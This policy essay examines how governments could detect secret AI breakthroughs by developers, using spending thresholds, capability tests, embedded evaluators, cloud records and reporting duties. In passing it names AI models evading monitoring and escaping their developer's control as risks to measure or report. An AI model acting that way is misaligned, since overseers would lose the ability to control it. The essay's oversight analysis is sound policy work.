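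Anthropic would easily qualify. It spends $1 billion on computing power about every nine days, though some of that goes to serving customers. The rules would also apply to a secret team of 15 inside the company, even if the team used a model too small for the current American threshold. But officials couldn't learn from a spending figure that the team exists, so the rules would have to include inspections or a duty to report.

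A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a company like DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, and renting that many at $2 an hour each would have cost about $880 million a year. A startup that spent $140 million on one training run and twice as much on experiments would spend $420 million in total. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover both, along with several companies that do nothing dangerous.

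This trigger costs little to apply because companies already keep accounts. But it is slow, since a startup could raise money, train a model and hide it for nine months before its first annual figures were due. Quarterly forecasts would help shorten that delay.

A company might also relabel its research as product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they discuss how to define work that improves AI so that the computing power companies use for it can be limited. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. However, they treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for slowing the industry down, but monitoring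 that did the same would miss a small team with a dangerous idea and few chips.

### What the models can do

A trigger based on capability would not depend on headcount or money. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea in December and published Anthropic's loss curve, but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

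Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. A lower loss is better. The score is Anthropic's version of a capability index from Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
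|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, largely because of the reasoning research that leaked as Q*. A monitor who tracked only loss would therefore have missed the most important secret OpenAI is known to have had at the time.

Kaplan also objects that laboratories can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He wants to combine several measures, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

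A capability trigger works only if someone runs the tests. A startup that trains a model privately can decide not to run them, and a manager who suspects what they would show may prefer not to know. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Even a good test shows only what a model could probably do, so an official could not learn from a high mathematics score that the model had spent the past three weeks breaking a cipher.

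Capability therefore works better for deciding whether to increase a company's duties than for identifying the company in the first place. A law could require anyone who uses a lot of computing power to test the resulting model, and impose heavier duties if the results were alarming.

### Evaluators in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to examine the model before its internal use sped up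 the company's research.

Several AI bills are before Congress, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main feature | Weakness against a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
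| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A company may never release the model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expose a secret team, because its evaluators would not have to wait for a release. But 18 months is twice the length of the longest secret about an AI's existence that can be dated.

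Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which would rely on private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), laboratories could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a list that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The government could block a model only if the harm exceeded $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

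People also disagree about whom to trust with monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators, and states that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they examine. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his company, Anthropic, is winning.

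Government evaluators wouldn't automatically be more independent. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is supposed to be a separate body, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public example of this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR explains that they also saw internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased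 models, along with forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

METR was unsure of its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index suggested 1.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

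The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it knew. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

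Anthropic's safety policy used a factor of two as an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused the change, but outsiders who read only the August report would have had little reason to ask whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

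An earlier review was a weaker check because the reviewers had less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the evidence was inadequate but accepted the report's conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any important field. A lack of public reports provides no reassurance when a company keeps its results secret.

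Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered. Bot Mutiny lists the removed items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

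Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. A law could settle this in advance by giving the regulator the full version and the public the redacted one.

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which suggests how an evaluator might miss a hidden team. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed compute allocation as one of three figures the public should be able to follow. An evaluator who can account for all of a company's machines has a good chance of noticing a project that nobody mentioned, so this accounting is probably the most useful check to require by law.

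Interviews are much less likely to turn up such a project. If METR had picked 15 people at random from a staff of 2,500, it would have had about a 9 per cent chance of meeting any of 15 insiders. METR presumably chose people who knew the subject, but it was studying a question Anthropic had agreed to, and nobody had asked it to look for secret projects.

METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. It acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. A legal right of access would remove the dependence on goodwill, and a ban on discussing jobs with the companies would remove this kind of conflict of interest.

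A large laboratory can easily afford the labor. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, and even ten such teams working all year would add little to a staff of thousands. Finding enough qualified people is probably harder than paying them.

### Chips and cloud customers

Evaluators can't be stationed at every startup, and nobody would know which ones to visit. But startups need chips, and most would have to rent them from cloud companies. To bill customers, cloud companies record each customer's name, the number of chips rented and the hours used.

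The hypothetical run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s (32,000 chips for 90 days). A law requiring suppliers to report any customer who used more than 5 million chip-hours in a year would easily catch this run, and probably a run of 10^25 operations, which needs about 7 million. The world's 15 million H100 equivalents provide about 131 billion chip-hours a year, so at most about 26,000 customers could exceed the limit. The real number would be far smaller, and a regulator could quickly remove the well-known companies from the list.

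Earlier American efforts set higher thresholds or focused on foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The startup's 32,000 chips would have been well below that threshold, but the order also covered training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, so it would not have covered an American startup.

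Cloud records count every use of the chips, including when a finished model works on a mathematical problem for weeks, which the American compute thresholds don't count. But 1,000 chips running for three weeks use only about half a million chip-hours, a tenth of the suggested limit. A customer could also divide its work among several suppliers, so the regulator would have to add up their records. Billing records also show only that a customer is using chips, not what it has found.

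A company that owns its chips doesn't appear in cloud providers' records. To find such companies, the regulator would need sales records from Nvidia and the other chipmakers, including resales. Neither kind of record would expose a team inside Google or Microsoft, because these companies own vast numbers of machines and could give the team some without billing anyone.

Foreign state projects need stronger monitoring, such as chips that record their own use. Baker estimates that inspecting data centers to check these records would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear inspections governments already accept. Governments would first have to develop inspection methods that don't expose the owner's data or software. Baker recommends that they start with an incomplete system and expand it when politics allows, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.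 Inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

### The NSA's unannounced review

The US government already examines some unreleased models but explains very little about this publicly. VandeHei says the NSA scrutinizes these models more thoroughly than people know, and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He thinks it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models in tests and to deal with an encryption crisis.

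The agency is also considering formal restrictions on cryptography research that uses AI, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

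The case for keeping such discoveries confidential is strong in cryptography, because an attacker can use a published weakness the same day, while a bank may need years to replace its encryption. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the laboratories' work. The arrangement did lead to a public warning. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued it sooner than even the companies had expected, then followed it with specific guidelines that all three companies welcomed.

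The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the main objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". American clearances bind only people who work in the United States or for American companies, so a mathematician in Paris or Beijing with a good model can look for the same weakness. Shafi Goldwasser, whose argument Anthropic and OpenAI cited, also says in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

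In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, and failed. Security clearances might delay a rival by keeping the details of a weakness from leaking, but they can't stop anyone from rediscovering it, as outsiders rediscovered the RSA method after GCHQ had found it.

Clearances would also cause practical trouble because they generally require American citizenship, which many AI researchers don't have. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Researchers who want to strengthen encryption also have to search for weaknesses, so a rule that stopped the search would slow defenders as well as attackers.

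Another reason for doubt is that the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness that endangers American communications also helps it spy on other countries. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Cary and Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the reports reach the country's main civilian spy agency. If the NSA saw reports first, it would also be tempted to use them for spying. It chose to warn the public in December, but for months before that the public couldn't have known there was a choice. A confidential system would be easier to trust if a separate office that does no codebreaking also received the reports.

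The review can work as monitoring only if the reviewers know whom to review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all talk to the NSA, but a startup of 40 people might never think to contact it.

### A duty to report, and somewhere to report it

A general duty to report dangerous discoveries would fill a gap that thresholds leave, because it would apply to developers and models of any size. Anyone who found that a model could break widely used encryption, design a novel pathogen or do most of the work of AI research would have to inform a government office within, say, a week, even if nobody had been harmed.

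The duty would impose no burden until somebody found something. Its weak point is that "dangerous" is too vague a term to base penalties on. The law would therefore need a short list of capabilities, and the next unexpected one may not be on it. The office could publish examples and answer questions from companies that were unsure.

A legal duty to report dangerous discoveries would help protect employees who speak up, even though a company that wants to hide a discovery will break the rule. In California, a researcher who reports a dangerous but lawful discovery may have no protection. If the company's silence were illegal, the same researcher would be reporting a violation, which the state's general whistleblower law already covers. The new law could also protect contractors and outside testers, and allow anonymous reports.

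Confidential reporting works better for a startup than for a small inner team at a large laboratory. If leaks occur at the illustrative rate of 0.001 per person a year and confidential reports are ten times as common, 50 insiders at a startup have about a 22 per cent chance of producing a report within six months, compared with 7 per cent for 15 insiders at a large laboratory. Reporting confidentially is much easier than leaking to the press, so the true increase might be more than tenfold, but nobody has measured it. Resident evaluators would also help, because an employee who would never write to a regulator might mention a worry to an evaluator who works in the same building.

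### Helping rivals and burdening startups

Companies can fairly object that every report creates more insiders. If 15 people know about a discovery, 20 officials read the report, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak within six months rises from about 0.75 to 1.7 per cent. If rivals make the same discovery independently at an average rate of once a year, the chance of that happening within the same six months is about 39 per cent. Confidential reporting therefore raises the risk of a leak by about one percentage point, which is small compared with the risk of rediscovery.

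Theft is a more serious worry than gossip. An office that collected every laboratory's discoveries would attract spies, and one insider like Klaus Fuchs or Edward Snowden could take them all. The best protection is to keep the methods out of the government's files. Officials need to know that a model can break a certain cipher, and what to replace it with, but most of them don't need to know how the attack works. The company that discovered it could show the details to a few experts on its own premises.

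Small firms have a different complaint. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Half a person-year of evaluators' time, plus the staff time to answer them, is trivial for Anthropic but a real burden for a company of 40 people.

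Duties that grow with capability would solve most of this problem. A startup that builds an app on somebody else's model would only have to report dangerous discoveries, and it would probably never make one. A startup that used more than 5 million chip-hours would also have to register, name a contact and run a standard set of tests. Evaluators would visit only if the results were alarming. At that point the company would have a system that could change the world, so it should be evaluated even if its staff is small.

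### What a combination would cover

| Measure | Startup | Team inside a large laboratory | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Only above the limit | Covers the company but doesn't reveal the team | No, because governments can hide budgets |
| Capability tests | If it has to test | If the testers can see the model | Only with the government's cooperation |
| Resident evaluators | Too few to go round | Best chance, with full compute records | Only if the government admits them |
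| Chip and cloud records | Best chance | Very little | New purchases, but not machines it already has |
| Duty to report and protected channels | Fair, if employees know the law | Weak, because few people know | Weak, unless legislators can receive reports |

Officials can identify a startup from cloud records and find out what it has built through required testing. They would learn of the training run from the cloud provider within weeks, long before the startup published annual accounts or released its model.

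The most promising way to monitor a team inside a laboratory is to combine resident evaluators with a complete account of how the laboratory uses its computing power. The evaluators should have the right to ask what any large job is for. Even this could miss a team that uses 1 per cent of the machines under an unremarkable project name. But hiding the work would at least require someone to lie to an evaluator in person, which is riskier than leaving it out of a quarterly summary.

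A state project is harder to monitor because the organization that would do the monitoring is also keeping the secret. Foreign governments can watch for chip purchases, new buildings and scientists who stop publishing. Amodei mentions that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use it to send a warning, but the hotline doesn't ensure that they will. In the United States, the law could require the president to brief a few congressional leaders of both parties, as it already does for covert operations. Officials told seven members of Congress about the atomic bomb in 1944, but only once they needed more money than they could hide. A legal duty would make such briefings happen earlier, though the leaders would then have to keep the secret too.

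The largest remaining gap is a small team that needs little computing power and decides to say nothing. It might be three people with a new training method, or one person using a finished model to work on a hard mathematics problem. Such a team would have no unusual computing bill, no evaluator and perhaps no colleague to object. Frisch and Peierls were in that position in 1940, and the British government learned of their finding because they sent it a memorandum.
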